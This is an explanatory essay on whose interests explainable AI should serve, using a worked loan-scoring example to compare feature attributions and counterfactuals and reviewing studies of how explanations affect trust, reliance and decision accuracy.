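# Whose interests explainable AI should serve: users' trust, the people decided about, or society

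## What an explanation of a machine decision is, and who receives it

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods and practices for giving people understandable accounts of what an AI system does and why. Most of the field deals with machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples, such as records of earlier borrowers, instead of following rules written by a person. The resulting system can be accurate yet opaque, even to the people who built it. Lenders, hospitals, employers and courts now use such systems when they make decisions about people. The staff who work with them and the people being decided about both have reason to ask how a result came about.

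Expert systems, the AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s, imitated specialists' reasoning with explicit rules. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, recall that the builders of these systems wanted explanations both for testing the system and for getting end users to trust it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, gave the field its present shape with a research programme in 2016. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, follow that programme in treating users' trust as the field's primary objective. Other writers, many of them from law and ethics, start from the people whose loan applications are rejected. They want explanations that help these people challenge the decision and help the public hold the lender to account. Both camps use much the same techniques and vocabulary, so their disagreement about whom an explanation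 is for is easy to miss.

### One refusal, explained two ways

Take an imaginary lender that scores applicants with this formula:

score = 2 × (income / 10,000) − 3 × (debt / 10,000) − postcode risk

Postcode risk is a number from 0 to 3 that the lender assigns to the area where the applicant lives. The lender approves anyone who scores 4 or more. An applicant with an income of 40,000, debts of 10,000 and a postcode risk of 2 scores 8 − 3 − 2 = 3, so the lender refuses the application.

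One kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which assigns each input, or "feature", a share of the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average applicant's score. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 45,000, debts of 10,000 and a postcode risk of 1, and so scores 5. The refused applicant scored two points lower, and the attribution divides those two points among the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the rule for a formula that adds up weighted inputs. Each input's share is its weight multiplied by this applicant's value minus the average value.

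- Income: 2 × (4 − 4.5) = −1
- Debt: −3 × (1 − 1) = 0
- Postcode: −1 × (2 − 1) = −1

So income and postcode each lowered the applicant's score by a point, and debt did not change it. A different starting point gives different shares, and the arithmetic is correct either way. Multiplying each weight by the applicant's own value, for example, amounts to a comparison with someone whose inputs are all zero, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out. Income then contributes +8, debt −3 and postcode −2, so debt now counts most against the applicant.

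The other kind of answer is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the inputs would have had to differ for the model's output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced the idea to the debate about automated decisions with a loan example of their own, in which an applicant on £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. For the refusal above, at least three such statements are true. The lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had had

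- 5,000 more income, or
- just over 3,333 less debt, or
- a postcode with a risk of 1.

A combination of changes would also work, for example 2,500 more income and about 1,670 less debt. Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes the inputs as little as possible, but which change is smallest depends on the measure. The debt cut is the smaller sum of money, but it is a third of the applicant's debt, while the extra income is an eighth of the applicant's income. They also concede that the smallest change may not be the most useful, since some things are much harder for a person to alter than others, and they suggest offering several counterfactuals. In practice, the lender usually has to choose which of the true explanations to give.

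The attribution against the average applicant gives debt a score of zero, yet paying off a third of the debt would have secured the loan. The two results are consistent because the attribution compares this applicant with the average one, while the counterfactual compares this applicant with the approval line. But a loan officer who had only the attribution might well tell the applicant, wrongly, that debt had nothing to do with the decision.

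Both explanations also leave out whether the formula is any good. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the question "Why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The postcode counterfactual would still be true if postcodes had no bearing on who repays.

### When nobody can read the formula

All of this was easy because the formula has three inputs and fits on one line. For a model that simple, Lundberg and Lee say, the best explanation is the model itself. Most models in use are not that simple. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms about every kind of AI use, from fraud detection to customer service, for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Gradient boosting, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, was the most common type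 of model, at 32% of uses. Of the firms already using AI, 81% applied some explanation method, and 64% used Shapley values, the technique behind Lundberg and Lee's rule. Among firms using or planning to use AI, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they had, largely because they had bought it from another company.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Applied to a model, the procedure starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how far the prediction moves at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. The order matters whenever inputs interact. Suppose the lender's model subtracted two points only from people who have both a below-average income and an above-average postcode risk. If income is revealed first, the prediction doesn't move until postcode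 is revealed, so postcode gets the whole −2. In the reverse order, income gets it. The average is −1 each, which is exactly the attribution from the simple formula, even though the two models work differently. With a postcode risk of 1, the applicant's score would have risen to 5 under this model but only to 4 under the simple formula.

Each extra input doubles the number of combinations, so software samples them instead of working through them all. It often also assumes that inputs vary independently, which income and postcode surely do not. The explanation a person receives is therefore an estimate, made after the decision by a second procedure, and it can be wrong. Martens and colleagues describe a credit model for which two runs of the same method, differing only in their random starting numbers, produce different sets of "important" features. They also imagine an explanation that cites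 employment stability although the model doesn't use it. Some versions of the mathematics allow such errors. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that one variant of Shapley values always gives zero to an input that never changes the prediction, but another does not guarantee this. According to Afroogh and colleagues, approximate explanations tend to be least accurate close to the line between approval and refusal. This affects applicants who miss approval by a single point, who have the most use for an accurate explanation.

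Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects what the model did, and they have many tests for this. One common test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the model still gives the same result. Another deletes those inputs and checks whether the result changes. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a missed payment or a past bankruptcy, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the missed payment passes the first test, because a missed payment alone is enough for a refusal. It fails the second, because the bankruptcy alone is also enough. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that well-known tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to people they refuse, which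 has to state the principal reasons. They examine a procedure that a US bank proposed for picking those reasons, and find that the purpose and format of the notice justify some of its choices but leave others unsupported. They argue that the word "faithful" does not settle which test to use, and that the choice must depend partly on what the explanation is supposed to do for the person who receives it.

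### Who is on the receiving end

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people concerned into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In its classification, loan officers are users and loan applicants are affected parties. It helps to split the affected parties into people the system scores and people it never scores but whose lives it still changes, which makes six roles in total.

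| Role | In the lending case | Typical reason for wanting an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The data scientists who build the scoring model | To find and fix errors |
| Deployer | The lender, which puts the model to use and answers for its decisions | To get staff and customers to accept it, and to comply with the law |
| End user | The loan officer who works with the score | To know when to rely on it |
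| Decision subject | The applicant | To understand the refusal, dispute it or do better next time |
| Affected public | Everyone else whose life, institutions or group standing the system changes, such as residents of a high-risk postcode where credit dries up | To judge whether the practice is fair |
| Regulator | The authority that sets and enforces the rules | To establish who is accountable |

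One person can hold several of these roles. In an earlier scheme, Preece and colleagues also listed the people whose personal data was used to train the system as a separate group. Here those would be past borrowers, who belong to the affected public even if they never apply for another loan.

Writers on explainable AI apply the word "user" to different groups of people. Preece and colleagues divide the people interested in explanations into developers, theorists, ethicists and users. In their example of an insurance company that uses an AI tool to decide whom to insure and at what price, the users include the staff who operate the tool, the company's director and the clients. They allow in a footnote that decision subjects might side with the ethicists instead, depending on how much power they feel they have over the outcome. *Explainability won't save AI*, a Brookings commentary by Jessica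 Newman, also calls people with a credit score "users". Afroogh and colleagues at one point count even regulators and compliance officers among the end users whose trust XAI should calibrate.

Some of this is loose writing, but in consumer products one person fills both roles. Someone who applies for a loan through a phone app, with no officer involved, both operates the system and is the person it decides about.

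The claim that "explanations should increase users' trust" is ambiguous because "users" can mean either the loan officer who reads a score or the applicant who is refused, and this ambiguity weakens arguments. For the officer, trust concerns how much weight to give the score, and it can be compared with how often the score is right. For the applicant, it may mean little more than leaving without complaint. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, so a reader of a study about "users" has to check who the participants were.

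### The two aims

According to the user-trust aim, explanations should give end users trust in a system. The careful version of this aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Few people defend the crude version, which counts any rise in trust as a success. Langer and colleagues describe how people who trust too little waste effort monitoring a system that works, while people who trust too much follow it when they ought to object. If the aim is calibrated trust, an explanation succeeds when it makes an officer trust an unreliable score less.

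The best argument for the user-trust aim is that it can also protect applicants, because the loan officer sees the score before a decision is made and has the authority to set it aside. Suppose the officer learns that debt weighs heavily in the formula, and knows that the applicant repaid half of theirs last week. The officer can correct the error on the spot, and the applicant gets the loan without having to complain or even know that anything went wrong. An explanation addressed to the applicant arrives after the refusal and helps only those with the time and confidence to act on it. If officers relied on scores as much as the scores deserved, many applicants who would never have read an explanation would benefit.

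The societal aim puts decision subjects and the affected public first, along with shared values such as fairness and accountability. Wachter and colleagues say an explanation should help decision subjects understand why the decision came out as it did, contest it, and see what would have to change for a better result. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) add that explanations for the wider public should support oversight and redress, and show how responsibility is distributed.

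This aim is strong because it addresses a question that calibrated trust cannot settle. Even if the lender's formula predicts repayment very well and the officer relies on it exactly as much as it deserves, the applicant has still lost a point for living in a poor area. Whether a lender may do that depends on what people owe one another, not on the officer's well-founded confidence in the prediction. The applicant did not choose the system and is harmed by the refusal, while the officer and the lender are not. If explanations go only to the people who operate the system, the people with the strongest reason to object to its rules are the last to learn them. Dhar and colleagues warn that explainability can then become a way to make a practice look legitimate.

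The two aims overlap more than their supporters sometimes admit. Wachter and colleagues write entirely from the decision subject's side, but they hope counterfactual explanations will build trust between organisations and the people they make decisions about. An officer who understands a score can also explain it better to an applicant. Supporters of the two aims disagree about what to do when an explanation serves one aim but not the other.

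### Why "different explanations for different people" is not enough

A natural response is to give each recipient the explanation that suits them instead of choosing between them. The officer gets an attribution on the screen, the applicant a couple of counterfactuals in plain language, and the regulator figures for all applicants together. Langer and colleagues offer the most developed version of this approach. They drew on more than 100 publications to list what people want from explanations, and matched each item with the groups most likely to want it: trust with users and deployers, fairness with affected parties and regulators, and debugging with developers. They admit that they mostly used common sense where the literature did not name a group, and that most of the publications assert that explanations meet these wants without testing it. *Explainability Is Not a Feature*, a position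 paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, similarly argues that explainability depends on people's roles, the context of the decision and the risks involved.

This is surely right as advice on design. A bar chart of Shapley values is no use to most applicants. Langer and colleagues also distinguish between being able to know whether a system is fair and the system being fair, a distinction any view needs. An explanation can directly enable people to know whether the system is fair, but making it fair requires someone to act on what they have learned.

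But tailoring explanations to their recipients does not settle whose needs come first when recipients want incompatible things. The applicant would like the exact figure, 5,000 more in income. The lender may object that exact figures help people game the score or reveal its approval threshold. Martens and colleagues list the second risk among the ways explanations go wrong. Langer and colleagues report an experiment on automated hiring in which extra information made the system seem more transparent but also made people less willing to accept it. That result would please a regulator who wants transparency but not a company that wants acceptance.

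A limited budget can also force a choice about who gets an explanation. Dhar and colleagues imagine a hospital that has little to spend on explanation tools and uses a model to predict which heart failure patients will be back within 30 days. The designers reasonably start with the clinician, who has to act fast, and produce a ranked bar chart of the factors behind each prediction. The chart suits the clinician, but Dhar and colleagues point out that the patient risks getting nothing. A lender would face the same problem if it could afford either a better screen for its officers or a staffed helpline for refused applicants, but not both. The principle that different people need different explanations supports buying both, so it doesn't help the lender choose.

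Langer and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They call for evaluating everyone's wishes case by case, and leave the question of which wishes and trade-offs are justified to ethics and law. They add that some wishes are not justified. For example, drivers may want a self-driving car that always puts the driver's survival first, which may be indefensible. But a case-by-case evaluation still requires a view of whose wishes matter more, and the user-trust and societal aims are competing views on that question. Leaving it open also has consequences. In a 2020 study of 20 organisations, described by Brookings, most of the explanations in use went to the organisations' own engineers for checking and debugging, and interviewees said that unclear objectives had held them back.

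## How an explanation is meant to give users well-founded trust

When a system recommends refusing a loan applicant, its explanation lists the inputs that counted most against them. Supporters of the user-trust aim expect the loan officer to compare those reasons with what they know about lending and about this applicant. They expect the officer to trust the recommendation more if the reasons make sense and less if they look odd, and then to accept or override it.

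How much an explanation should change an officer's trust depends on how much more often odd reasons accompany wrong recommendations than right ones. Suppose the system is right in 80 cases out of 100, so an officer who knows nothing else should be 80% confident in any one recommendation. Suppose also that the reasons look odd in 16 of the 20 wrong cases but only 2 of the 80 right ones. Odd reasons should then lower the officer's confidence to 2 in 18, or 11%, and sensible ones should raise it to 78 in 82, or 95%. But if the reasons look odd in a fifth of the right cases and a fifth of the wrong ones, they carry no information, so the officer's confidence should stay at 80%, however convincing an explanation seems.

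### Where the aim comes from

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made the case for this kind of checking when they introduced LIME, a method that can explain a single prediction from any model. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a document, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which copies that resemble the original count for more. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

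L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, π measures how close each copy is to the original case, L measures how badly g imitates f near that case, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The weights in g are the explanation. The Ω term is included for the reader, because nobody can check hundreds of weights against their own experience.

Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME shows that sneezing and headache counted towards flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can then use medical knowledge to judge whether those are good grounds for the diagnosis. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. They thought an explanation could raise trust in a model even when its prediction was wrong. For example,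 when an image classifier mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, LIME showed that the fretboard was responsible.

They also tested whether explanations lower trust in a model that doesn't deserve it. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Then they showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten students trusted the model to work in the real world before they saw explanations of these predictions, and three did afterward.

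Every student saw a bad model, so this striking drop could reflect either well-founded distrust or a general loss of confidence that would have affected a good model too. Another of their experiments avoids this problem, because people had to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. One classifier scored 94% on newsgroup posts like those it had learned from but only 57% on religion websites, because it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" in message headers. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 89% on the posts and 69% on the websites. Anyone who went by the usual test score would have picked the worse one. People without expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better one after seeing explanations from both.

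Choosing between models is more the lender's job than the loan officer's, though. Everyone also knows enough about wolves to see that a model shouldn't identify them by the snow in a photo, but an officer who reads that postcode lowered a score by a point may not know whether people in that area really repay less often.

DARPA took up the same idea that year. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, told prospective contractors that users needed to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. One slide shows a user who first asks "When can I trust you?" and later knows when to trust the system, and so when not to. Gunning planned to measure "appropriate future use and trust", as well as whether explanations satisfied users, helped them understand the system accurately and improved their work. Most of this would have been unnecessary if the programme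 had only wanted to increase trust.

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) describe the users DARPA had in mind, such as an intelligence analyst who has to weed out false alarms from a system that recommends activity to investigate, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a route. An explanation first shapes the user's mental model, their idea of how the system works and where it fails. This affects how well they do their job, and the whole experience leads to appropriate or inappropriate trust. The people the analyst decides to investigate do not receive the explanation.

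### Trust, reliance and a hundred loan decisions

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. An officer can follow a score without trusting it, perhaps because the queue is long and every override needs a form. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that differences in people's trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much they followed the AI's advice. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing whether officers follow the score.

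Watching what users do isn't enough either. Suppose the lender's system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and all 20 errors are refusals of people who would have repaid. Without explanations, the officer follows 72 right outputs and 10 wrong ones. With explanations, the officer finds the system more convincing and follows 78 right outputs and 16 wrong ones. Suppose too that the right outputs the officer overrides are all refusals, so each of these overrides produces a bad loan. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the results for an officer who overrides exactly the 18 recommendations with odd-looking reasons.

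| | Right outputs followed | Wrongful refusals | Bad loans from overrides | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 72 of 80 | 10 | 8 | 82% | 82% |
| Explanations that persuade | 78 of 80 | 16 | 2 | 94% | 82% |
| Explanations that expose errors | 78 of 80 | 4 | 2 | 82% | 94% |

Persuasive explanations raise reliance from 82 to 94 cases and leave accuracy at 82%. A lender that measured only accuracy would conclude that they did nothing, while measuring reliance would make them look like a success. But six more people are refused a loan they should have had, in exchange for six fewer bad loans. The lender may not notice these mistaken refusals, because bad loans show up as losses but refused applicants never get the chance to prove that they would have repaid.

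Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review the measures that would detect this. Over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, rises here from 10 of 20 chances to 16 of 20. Under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice, falls from 8 of 80 to 2 of 80. The review covers 22 studies, all chosen because they tried to measure appropriate reliance. Of these, 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance. Accuracy was the most common measure, reported in 16.

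Even these figures don't account for what the officer would have decided alone. If the officer would have refused some of the 16 people anyway, the system didn't mislead the officer in those cases. Raees and Papangelis therefore also describe measures for which the officer first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice, then makes a final decision. These measure how often the officer corrects a wrong decision after right advice, and how often they keep a right decision despite wrong advice. An officer who does both well has the calibrated trust that DARPA asked for. Total reliance can't show this, because it is 82% both for the officer with no explanations and for the officer who catches most of the errors.

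### Why trustworthiness might come first

Trustworthiness is different again, because it belongs to the system and not to the person using it. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, give the example of a judge who puts great trust in a racist system for assessing defendants. They contrast the judge with an elderly person who doesn't trust a navigation system despite knowing that it works reliably. In their definition, a system is trustworthy to a particular person in a particular context if

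- it works properly in that context, and
- the person would be justified in believing so, if they came to believe it.

A new cancer detection system might therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. On this account, "works properly" is deliberately vague, but it covers more than the written specification. A hiring system must be fair to work properly, even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement. By that standard, the officer's confidence in a lender's formula could be misplaced even if the formula predicts repayment very well.

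Kästner and colleagues were responding to the common claim that explanations increase trust, which they think does not hold in general. Some people already trust a system as much as they can, some explanations reveal a fault and should lower trust, and others are too technical for the reader to use. This may disappoint a company that only wants more customers, but it need not be a problem for a society that wants people to trust reliable systems appropriately.

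So they advise designers to work on trustworthiness first. Designers have a good deal of control over whether a system works and what evidence comes with it, but much less over trust, which also depends on advertising, past experience and what other people think. There is also a moral reason to do so, since a racist system in court will do more wrong than a fair one, whether or not the judge trusts it. They add that trust in a bad system tends to collapse when it fails, while people can come to trust a good one over time.

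The moral argument seems to me the most important one for applicants, and it doesn't depend on explanations. Explanations are relevant to the second half of the definition, because an accurate one can help justify someone's belief that the system works, but a good test record can too. The oncologist might reasonably rely on a large clinical trial without understanding the system any better.

### If trusting means not checking

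*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) defines trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. For instance, someone who trusts a colleague with the accounts rarely or never checks them. Trust is well-founded when the person has good grounds for believing that the system is trustworthy, its trustworthiness causes that belief, and the belief is why they check less. Explainability would contribute to trust only if it justified the belief and thereby justified less checking.

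They argue that it does neither for the user. Testing establishes how reliable a system is, with or without explanations. An opaque model that has succeeded on many varied cases deserves more trust than an explainable one tested only on a small dataset. Developers may use explanations to find and fix errors, but it is the improved model's tested reliability that justifies trust. A doctor who reads an explanation to decide whether an output is right is monitoring the system, and on this definition, closer monitoring means less trust.

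Ferrario and Loi find a better role for explanations by considering a patient's trust in a doctor who uses AI, rather than trust in the AI alone. In their example, an experienced dermatologist disagrees with an AI about whether a skin lesion is cancer, but hesitates to overrule it because it is more accurate on average than doctors with the same experience. An explanation then shows that the pixels that most influenced the AI's output are far from the lesion. The dermatologist concludes that the AI has probably made a mistake and follows their own judgement. The explanation makes the doctor and the AI more reliable together, though it doesn't improve the AI itself, so the patient has better reason to trust them. More generally, public trust in AI depends on being able to trust the people who use it not to rely on it completely.

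Much of this depends on how trust is defined. If it means confidence that an output is right, the dermatologist's explanation clearly affected it, because it gave information about this case that an average accuracy figure could not. That is close to what DARPA wanted, and Ferrario and Loi don't deny that it happens. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) gives some support to their choice of words by arguing that people may need trust because explanation is difficult. On that view, an officer would need to trust a score only if they couldn't fully check it.

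Their argument still rules out the popular inference that finding the explanations clear is reason enough for an officer to check fewer scores. It also moves the user-trust aim closer to the societal one, because the trust that ultimately counts is the patient's or the applicant's. But only experiments can settle whether explanations make doctors or loan officers more reliable, as Ferrario and Loi acknowledge. A patient who relaxes because a doctor is involved gains nothing if the doctor merely clicks "accept".

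### When the applicant does the trusting

Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, go further and derive a duty to applicants from trust. They use "users" and "data subjects" to mean customers, employees, job applicants and others whose data a company processes. These people have to trust the company. Because a company such as a lender can bear responsibility, this account avoids an objection that *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports from some philosophers, who say that nobody can trust an AI system because it has no feelings and can't bear responsibility.

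Kim and Routledge begin their argument with informed consent. Someone who applies for a credit card agrees to let the company process their data, but this consent means little unless they know roughly what they are agreeing to. A company that uses machine learning often can't say in advance what its system will infer from the data or what errors it will make. Kim and Routledge conclude that initial consent is incomplete unless the company also assures people that it will answer for what it could not foresee. Its readiness to explain itself afterwards is evidence of that commitment.

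They derive two rights from this. People harmed or wronged by a decision have a right to a remedial explanation, and everyone whose data the company uses has a right to an updating explanation. The second right exists because trust should change with the evidence, and people can't decide whether to keep trusting a company if they never learn what it has done with their data.

In 2019 a husband received an Apple Card credit limit twenty times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, stated that it didn't base decisions on gender. Kim and Routledge think the wife was owed a remedial explanation, including an account of which features led to her result. They argue that money alone would not have been enough, because without an explanation nobody can tell who was responsible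 or what needs correcting, and because a real apology includes an explanation.

This is a good answer to the view that trust only concerns the officer using the system, but it is weak because it relies on consent. Kim and Routledge accept that the right to an explanation loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary, and courts and tax offices don't usually ask for it. Companies could also offer assurances other than explanations, such as independent audits. Some companies make their money by tracking and manipulating their customers, and it may be reasonable not to trust them at all. Kim and Routledge reply that explanations would at least help people find this out. The wider debate about what companies and governments owe individuals doesn't depend on this argument.

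### The last person who can stop an error

Even without any duty to applicants, there is a good case for giving the officer an explanation, because the officer is often the last person who can stop an error before it harms someone. In the hundred loan decisions, explanations that expose errors cut wrongful refusals from 10 to 4, and the six people who benefit don't have to do anything. If the lender spent the money on appeals instead, then to get the same result, six of the ten people wrongly refused would have to realise that something was wrong, complain and win.

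But this works only if the explanation is accurate and stable, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's explanations are themselves uncertain. The reasons also have to look different when the system is wrong. If a wrongful refusal cites low income and high debt, just as a rightful one does, nothing in the explanation alerts the officer to the mistake.

The officer then needs to know something the system doesn't, as the dermatologist did, and to use that knowledge. But people tend to examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they already agree with its conclusion, according to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. An officer who was already inclined to refuse an applicant is therefore unlikely to look for a flaw in the reasons. Officers also need enough time to check the reasons and the authority to override the system.

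Finally, the officer has to care about wrongful refusals as well as bad loans. Suppose the lender pays bonuses for keeping bad loans down. The officer who is merely persuaded by explanations and the officer who uses them to catch errors each make two bad loans. They get the same bonus, although the first has wrongly refused 16 people and the second 4.

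## What experiments find about explanations and users' reliance

An explanation could help a loan officer catch more of a system's mistakes, or it could just make the officer agree with the system more often. Researchers have run dozens of experiments relevant to this question. In a typical experiment, one group makes decisions with an AI's recommendations, another gets the same recommendations with explanations, and the researchers compare how many decisions each group gets right.

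Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 27 articles about tasks in which people choose from a fixed set of answers. The tasks used different scoring systems, so Haag converted each result to a standardised mean difference:

d = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation

People who had both an AI's advice and its explanations outscored people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. They outscored people who had the advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations did better than 54% of the people with advice alone. The figure would be 50% if explanations made no difference.

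Some of that small gain may not be real. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns about bias, and 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in those with the lowest risk. A common weakness was that researchers reported too little about how they had assigned people to groups. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, explanations that show similar past cases 0.07, and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

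So most of the benefit of an explained recommendation comes from the recommendation itself. If a lender introduces scores and explanations together and its officers then make better decisions, it can't conclude that the explanations helped.

### When the AI is better than the person

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied a stricter test, asking whether a person and an AI together do better than whichever of the two does better alone. Across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, people with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64 on a scale like Haag's, but worse than the better of the two, by 0.23. Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

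Whether people or the AI were better at the task did make a difference. One research team used an AI that was right 73% of the time in two tasks. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. In the second, they classified pictures of birds and got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

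Lending may be more like the hotel reviews. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists an earlier experiment in which people predicted loan defaults with the help of an AI that explained itself. The help closed about 68% of the gap between their unaided performance and the AI's. If a lender's formula also predicts repayment better than its officers do, their overrides will tend to make decisions less accurate unless something helps them choose the right cases to override, as explanations are supposed to do.

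### Agreeing with wrong advice

In most of the experiments that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI was so much better than the participants that anyone could do well by always agreeing with it. They therefore designed an experiment with an AI about as accurate as an average person, so that always agreeing with it wouldn't be enough to do well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence as a percentage, and some also saw an explanation.

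On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the confidence figure, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it most. Explanations brought no significant gain in the other two tasks either.

Although these totals were similar, people's behaviour changed. On the beer reviews and the law questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The persuaded officer in the hundred loan decisions changed in the same way. When participants described how they had used the AI, only about 5% mentioned using explanations to check its reasoning, as an officer is supposed to do under the user-trust aim.

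Higher-quality explanations were more popular but did not make participants significantly more accurate. For some of the beer reviews, a researcher picked out the most convincing phrases instead of leaving this to the AI. Of the participants who saw the researcher's explanations, 53% found them useful, compared with 38% for the AI's.

Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI that explained its outputs reduced their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

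All these explanations were partial accounts of a model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of showing people the whole model, in four experiments with 3,800 people who estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model added up weighted inputs, as the imaginary lender's formula does. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price. Some had a version of the model with two inputs and others had one with eight, but both versions predicted the same price for each apartment except one.

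People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people did, although following it more closely would have improved their estimates. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, its prediction was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

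Information overload seems to be the reason. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared among participants who saw a note about the apartment's odd layout. For a loan officer, a short warning that an applicant is unlike the people the model learned from might be more useful than a display of everything the model took into account.

### Making people think first

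In the third apartment experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model's. Those who could see the weights then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this kind of remedy more directly. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time and explained them with figures for carbohydrate and flavour.

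Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The others saw the same material only after they clicked a button to ask for it, made their own decision, or waited 30 seconds. These obstacles were meant to make them think. The table shows the results for the 199 people in the analysis.

| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Explained advice after an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
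| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The advice itself may have caused the fall from 49% to 8%, since no group received advice without explanations. Comparing the last two columns is more informative because both groups saw the same explanations. The obstacles more than tripled the number of errors people caught but hardly changed overall accuracy, which implies that people also rejected some good advice.

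Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Catching more wrongful refusals might justify a few extra bad loans, but an experiment that scores both errors equally can't show whether it does.

The obstacles also helped some people more than others. Among participants who enjoy demanding thinking, the share of fully correct answers to questions the AI got wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. If loan officers differ in the same way, an applicant's chance of avoiding a wrongful refusal will depend partly on which officer reviews the application.

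### What a trust questionnaire measures

Many researchers ask people whether they trust the system instead of observing their decisions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists typical questions, such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" *MetaExplainer* (2025) reports that more than 90% of 20 participants responded positively when asked whether a new explanation tool had helped them build trust in the AI, but the tally counted neutral answers as satisfied.

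People's ratings of their own trust can't show whether the trust is deserved, because that depends on how often the system is right. Officers might rate their trust at 4 out of 5 whether their system is right in 95% of cases or in 60%. To test whether explanations produce calibrated trust, researchers would have to vary the system's reliability and check whether people's trust varies with it.

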